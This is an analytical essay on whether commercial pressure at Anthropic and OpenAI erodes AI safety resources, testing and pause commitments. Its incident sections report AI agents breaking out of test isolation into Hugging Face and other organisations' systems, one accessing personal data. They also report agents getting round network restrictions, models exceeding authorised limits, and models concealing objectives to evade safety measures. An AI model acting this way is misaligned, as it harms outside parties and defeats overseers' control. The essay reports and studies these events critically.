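Anthropic also warned that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. As AI does more of the work of building AI, new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

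These statements are weak evidence that any of this has happened. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and much of the wording is about what "may" or "could" happen. But a company can also be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had understated the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company.

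Anthropic disclosed an estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Some of the violations may be harmless, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its models. Even so, removing these customers would reduce the sales figures that investors watch.

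### Safety staff and computing power

The best-known dispute over safety resources took place at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

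Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. The company broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike was in a position to know how much computing his team got, so his account is good evidence about OpenAI in early 2024. OpenAI has grown and reorganised in the two years since, which makes his account poor evidence about the company now.

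Anthropic's published accounts don't show how much computing its safety researchers used. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, but that total combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of developing models.

Anthropic reportedly also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. Mint puts Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous 12 months at $6.6 million, which implies a workforce of a little over 5,000, so about 3 per cent of the staff moved. Anthropic gave up the product work those engineers would have done, but it might have made much the same move for commercial reasons alone, because customers want a reliable service that keeps their data private. The figure of 150 also doesn't show how many people study whether Anthropic's models are dangerous.

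Headcount is becoming a less useful measure of safety resources. In September, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same amount of time checking code as before, each line would get about a forty-fifth as much of their time. Software can do some of the checking, and less is needed if much of the new code is unimportant. Still, Anthropic warned investors that its models might work too fast for human reviewers to monitor them.

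The models also do a growing share of the safety research, which could allow a small team to do much more. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misbehaving models "could undermine that work". The company also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their behaviour might decline as a result. A developer in this position has to put more effort into safety just to understand each new model as well as it understood the last.

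Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned in September 2026 after less than a year. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's view, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay.

### Testing time and outside evaluation

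In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had months to examine earlier models, including six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. People who knew about the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

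OpenAI's reply may well be right about part of the testing, since a computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model in an hour. Automation helps less when testers do not know what they are looking for. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour can take several weeks, so a tester who has only several days could miss it.

Testing time is especially hard to protect. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a month, close to what Anthropic earned in the third quarter, and a new model would raise that by 10 per cent. Every month of extra testing delays $600 million of revenue, while employing 200 testers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. The company could afford a large, well-paid testing team and still be reluctant to let it delay a release by a month, so a count of its safety staff would give too favourable a picture.

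Even with more time, testers would not find everything a model can do. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Millions of users will try things that no testing team thought of. A company can release a model to a few customers first, but this also delays revenue.

Since 2025 both companies have promised more outside scrutiny. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. Altman said that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators inside a company could see tests as they happen, instead of relying on access to a finished model a few days before its release. Their value will depend on what they can see and publish, and on whether anyone has to act on their objections. The commitments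 alone do not show how the companies will behave when an evaluator wants to delay a valuable product.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic sets out its safety rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Anthropic describes it, the policy identifies levels of capability and use at which a model needs stronger protections. These levels cover chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate protections were not ready.

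A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the 2026 event most clearly connected to commercial pressure, because the condition refers directly to competitors. The change also removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to rush.

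The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will carry on and take the lead. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called building it too fast "reckless". The argument is stronger if other developers are less careful and would not follow Anthropic's example. Its weakness is that every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Amodei's answer was to ask for industry-wide coordination. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

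Dropping the pledge may have changed less than it seems, because a pledge that a company would have broken anyway offers little protection. Anthropic did pause some riskier training later in 2026, but outsiders had lost a commitment they could hold it to.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

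METR's conclusion explains what the agents were doing, but not why the isolation failed or why nobody stopped them. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took a week to notice something on this scale, which suggests that its monitoring was inadequate. It may have had too few people or been in a hurry, or its engineers may not have imagined that agents would cooperate in this way. Only the first two explanations would implicate commercial pressure, and the agents' behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them from the third.

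Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. It disclosed in its prospectus that four models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One early model gained control of another organisation's system and accessed an individual's personal data. The prospectus may describe events that Anthropic had already made public, although NDTV calls the failures previously undisclosed. Anthropic had announced in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it had disclosed a fourth incident in September.

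Anthropic attributed the access to a mistake that left the test environment connected to the internet. The company's outside testing partner made the mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

Even a well-funded, unhurried team can get a setting wrong, so the incident alone does not suggest commercial pressure. The length of the sessions is more troubling. Someone watching the tests could have noticed the outside connection long before 34 hours had passed, and an automatic check could have stopped the test at once. Either would have cost money, though the automatic check probably not much. To connect the failure with commercial pressure, an investigator would have to find out whether anyone had proposed such a check and why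 the company or its partner had not installed it.

It would also matter who was investigating. Most of what outsiders know about the breaches at Anthropic comes from the company itself. OpenAI's incident had a stronger review because two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined it. However, METR set out to study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, not OpenAI's budgets.

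### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI twice held up training in the following months, at some cost to itself. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

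The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round restrictions on its network access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had tools, until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected this pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, agents had gone beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

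OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in September. This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it before the public had the model.

These decisions count against the view that AI developers always put revenue first, but they do not show that safety concerns alone were decisive. After the Hugging Face attack, another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, since few companies would want to give it access to their systems. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to stop, and it might act differently if customers were less likely to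 notice a danger. The August pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

Anthropic responded to its incidents by suspending some pre-release cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Suspending the tests reduced the chance of another accident during testing, but it also meant learning less about what the models could do. A company that kept releasing models without such tests would risk releasing one whose abilities it didn't fully understand, and that risk could be at least as large as the one it avoided.

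Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company said it had postponed the first stage of training, though several headlines called this a halt or a pause. It warned investors that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors.

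Unlike the other pauses, Anthropic presented this one as a precaution against a future theft of the model's weights. That makes it more like the steady preventive spending that is easiest to cut, and the company accepted the delay while rivals were releasing models every few weeks. But the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and a thief could use them to compete with it, so protecting them serves shareholders as well as the public. Spending a month checking whether the model itself was safe, with no commercial gain and no recent accident, would have been a harder test of the company's priorities.

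## What the industrial evidence implies for AI developers

AI developers, like refiners, can gain in the short term by skipping work that prevents a rare disaster. Researchers have compared AI with hazardous industries since at least 2018, when *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argued that anyone using AI in high-risk work must operate as a "high-reliability organization". The term comes from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that avoided accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the idea to companies that build AI and warned of "safetywashing", in which a company exaggerates how much its work contributes to safety.

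Two papers make fuller comparisons. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines the Challenger launch, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It finds pressure to produce, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, internal divisions that kept warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who had lost their independence. It argues that AI developers have all four problems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lessons from a wider range of disasters.

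Both papers start from disasters and look back at their causes, so they can't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. Barkett and colleagues admit this, and also that the evidence about AI developers would look much the same if the companies were learning rather than drifting. They suggest telling the two apart by what prompts a company to change its safety policy. New information about safety would point to learning, and competitors' moves would point to drift. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause looks like drift on this test, because the new condition refers to competitors, but it is only one revision.

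The comparison with BP is an inference, because neither paper traces a financial target through a company's budget to a failed safeguard, the way investigators did at Texas City. The comparison works better for some parts of the mechanism than for others.

### What probably carries over

A developer that releases a model a month early earns that month's revenue. A disaster that more testing would have prevented might come much later or never, and other people would bear much of the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares this with nuclear power, where US law caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can buy. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. BP could afford to compensate the victims of the Texas City explosion, but even without a legal cap, the worst AI accidents that people worry about could cost far more than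 any developer is worth.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds to Shavell's model the fact that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. It draws on work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the effect on how much care a company takes depends on what most threatens its survival. If the main threat is an accident, the company may take even more care than one that could pay for all the damage, but if the main threat is weak sales, it may take less care than Shavell's model predicts. Anthropic has enough cash that weak sales are not an immediate threat, but its computing commitments could make them one if growth slowed.

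Successful safety work is also hard to see at an AI developer. If testers find a fault and engineers fix it, nobody can point to the accident they prevented. Managers may doubt a warning when nothing has gone wrong yet. Kroll and colleagues describe how a test by risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank changed the assumptions in its model in response, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. An AI developer that dislikes the result of a safety test could also change the test, and outsiders might never know.

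The evidence on pay at AI companies is more limited. Kroll and colleagues write that these companies' internal goals reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers lack a veto. They describe a general pattern without figures, so this is much weaker evidence than BP's bonus formula. Many employees do own shares, though, which gives them a reason to care about growth. Under multitask theory, we would expect this to lead to some neglect of safety, but not complete neglect, since some people join these companies because they worry about AI.

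### Where the comparison is weaker

Unlike a neglected pipe, which gets thinner, a trained model does not change unless someone changes it. Its safeguards can still become inadequate, for instance when users find ways around them or the company gives the model access to new tools.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a repair backlog may be a list of strange test results that nobody has explained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model produces 35 such results and the safety team can investigate ten a month. If the company releases a model every three months, the team falls behind by five results each time, or 20 a year. If it releases one every four months, the team keeps up. Unlike the refinery's backlog, this one doesn't cause its own growth unless incidents take investigators away from their normal work. Some of the unexplained results will stop mattering when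 the company retires the old model, but others may turn up again in its successor.

AI developers are growing and hiring, and the pressure on them is mostly for speed, so BP's budget cuts are also a poor guide to them. Better comparisons are Chernobyl and the metal mines that became more dangerous when prices rose. Kroll and colleagues recount that a safety test at Chernobyl was scheduled for the daytime but was delayed for many hours because nearby factories with end-of-quarter quotas needed power. The late shift then ran the test without recognising the danger. More money for safety would not have solved that problem, and it would not help an AI safety team that has plenty of staff but only a week to test a model.

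Developers can often correct a fault in every copy of a model within days, whereas Texas City's owners kept an open stack for half a century. But models are also replaced quickly, so people have less experience with each one, and until the developer finds a fault, every copy has it. Developers also increasingly use models to check the work of other models. If several checks rely on the same model, they can all miss the same fault, much as a transmitter and its alarm can fail together if they share a signal.

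Nobody knows the probability of a major AI accident even roughly. Refiners have decades of fires and explosions to learn from, and their estimates are still poor. When the risk is this uncertain, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues argue that engineers had to prove the Challenger launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. They would require AI developers to have positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. That seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, but nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a strict version of the rule would stop all releases.

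A more hopeful difference is that people use AI models so much that small incidents are frequent, and the break-ins of 2026 gave a warning before anything worse happened. A refinery might wait years for a warning that clear. But the number of incidents can be misleading, as injury rates were at BP. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI incidents are becoming rarer for a given amount of use, while the largest losses are growing. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a lawsuit over false claims, made by Google's AI search feature, that cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

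### The price of delaying a release

For a refinery, the risky choice was to delay a repair. For an AI developer, delaying a release is usually the cautious choice, so the calculation works the other way round. If a delay costs K, reduces the probability of an accident by Δp, and the accident would cost L, the delay is worthwhile when

Δp × L > K

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delay for more testing costs the developer $500 million. A serious accident would cost the developer $10 billion but do $200 billion of harm in total.

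| Losses counted | Size of the loss | Cut in accident probability that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the developer bears | $10 billion | More than 5 percentage points |
| All losses | $200 billion | More than 0.25 percentage points |

If the extra testing would reduce the risk by one percentage point, it would save the developer an expected $100 million and save everyone together $2 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses will release the model without it, even though the total benefit of the delay is four times its cost. In this example, if the risk starts below 5 per cent, the developer will not delay even for testing that removes the risk completely.

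Society's loss from the delay may be more or less than the developer's $500 million. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, part of the developer's loss is the rival's gain. If the model would have helped doctors treat patients, the public loses something too.

Rivals can also affect whether a delay is worth its cost. Suppose customers move to a less carefully tested model during the delay, adding 0.8 percentage points of risk. The delay now reduces the total risk by only 0.2 points, which is too little to justify $500 million even counting all losses. Developers often argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and with these numbers they would be right. The argument fails if the rival's model would have been just as widely used anyway.

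Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with more elaborate models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) considers a company deciding how long to hold back a new AI model from general release so that defenders can use it before attackers. Because the company weighs its own cost of waiting, it may choose a shorter period than would be best for society. The paper's model can't determine how many days the company should wait, partly because there is no public data on what delay costs.

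*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both be harmed by a disaster that either caused. Suppose deployment costs $1 billion, has a 90 per cent chance of going well, and would cost each developer $10 billion if it went badly. A developer that counts only its own loss will deploy if the prize for success is at least about $2.2 billion ((1 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.9). If it counted both developers' losses, it would require about $3.3 billion. The model leaves out harm to the public, so the real gap between the two thresholds is probably wider.

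### Which remedies exist by late 2026

On 6 July 2026, the Illinois governor signed the most demanding US state law on AI safety. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay independent auditors to check every year that they comply. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

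The duties that Hunton lists do not include a safety review before a company cuts its safety staff, computing power or testing time. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the audits check compliance with the framework, and each developer writes its own. A company whose framework did not specify how long testing should take could halve the time and still pass the audit.

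The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the act's voluntary code of practice, a company's management should make sure that the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money and computing power. This is the closest thing to a rule about safety resources, but it does not include a review of each cut in those resources.

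Some people would guarantee the resources instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal for minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. It compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from research on more capable models, and finds that neither is always cheaper. A minimum share might have helped OpenAI's team, which reportedly never got the 20 per cent it was promised. But a company could meet the minimum by relabelling other research as safety research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests counting only research that improves safety relative to a model's general capabilities.

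AI has no established equivalent of the refiners' indicators for overdue inspections and other neglected safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points to hazard logs, which other industries use to record each known hazard and who has to deal with it. AI developers already publish some of the information needed, such as test results and descriptions of risks. They could also publish the share of planned tests they finished before a release, or how long serious findings had gone unresolved. Unlike a count of incidents, those figures would show whether a company was keeping up its safeguards.

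The main American agreement is the White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

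The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A developer can therefore look for an auditor who is cheap or easy to satisfy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, questions this kind of arrangement by asking who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits and could benefit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

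There may also be too few qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges the shortage but notes that product-testing laboratories grew once enough customers wanted them. It recommends that auditors examine a company's safety culture as well as its policies, which would help with problems like those at Texas City, where many of the written rules were adequate.

A company also needs someone who can stop a release. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company must not only let people raise concerns but also agree in advance to treat certain objections as decisive. Under its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a model's release. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AI more capable than people at most work, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition had been met.

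A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, who can overrule or replace its managers. The company's public-benefit status lets the directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue if they fail to balance the two properly.

| Remedy | What exists by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review of cuts to staff, computing or test time | EU code asks management to oversee resources | No review of individual cuts |
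| Indicators of safeguard upkeep | Published frameworks and some test results | No common measures |
| Pay that rewards safety | Not among the Illinois duties or the accord's controls | Left to each company |
| Board committee | OpenAI has one, and the accord's signatories aim to have theirs meet by January 2027 | Depends on what managers tell it |
| Outside auditors | The accord's signatories later agreed to hire one by the end of December 2026, and Illinois requires audits from 2028 | Few agreed standards |
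| Power to stop a release | OpenAI's board committee, and Anthropic's directors | Insiders decide whether to use it |

### Restraint, rules and coordination

Developers have commercial reasons to prevent faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. At the signing of the accord, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that a safer product is, up to a point, a better one and can be more profitable. These commercial reasons are weaker when the people harmed are not customers, because a model that helps a terrorist may still work perfectly well for everyone who pays for it.

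Voluntary restraint is faster than regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training within weeks of discovering problems in 2026, whereas the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Developers also know more about their models than any regulator does. It is unclear whether restraint can last when a rival might take advantage of it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can race ahead or stay at a pace that safety research can match. Exceeding that pace risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the safe pace. The firms then do better by holding back together if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 5 per cent a year, which is the growth they give up.

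Even then, the firms may not manage to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they race when the risk is low, and in a middle range of risk they could settle into either racing or restraint. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because one can build up a lead before the other responds. The model assumes that a disaster would ruin both firms, so it gives less reason for optimism about accidents that would mostly hurt other people.

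Supporters of binding rules want them to cover companies that would not hold back voluntarily. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jon Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, who called requirements like those in Illinois "modest" for technology on this scale. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of the $500 million cost of delay in the invented example. For the law to deter a company in that position, the company would have to fear bad publicity or lawsuits much more than the fine.

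A coalition of start-ups objected to the cost of audits, but the law requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. TechNet, an industry group, made the better objection that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also finds that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. That is a good reason to write standards before the first audits in 2028, though the standards will probably improve only once auditors try to use them.

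The remaining option is for developers to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. The worry is serious because an agreement to delay new products would normally count as a restriction of competition. An agreement limited to testing standards would be easier to defend than one that set release dates, but it might slow developers less.

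Coordination would address the problem of a cautious developer possibly losing customers to a careless one. The accident record contains no good test of whether it would work, because refiners could make their own sites safer without an agreement to slow down. When a refinery shuts a unit for repairs, its competitors may sell more gasoline, but their plants do not usually become much more dangerous as a result.
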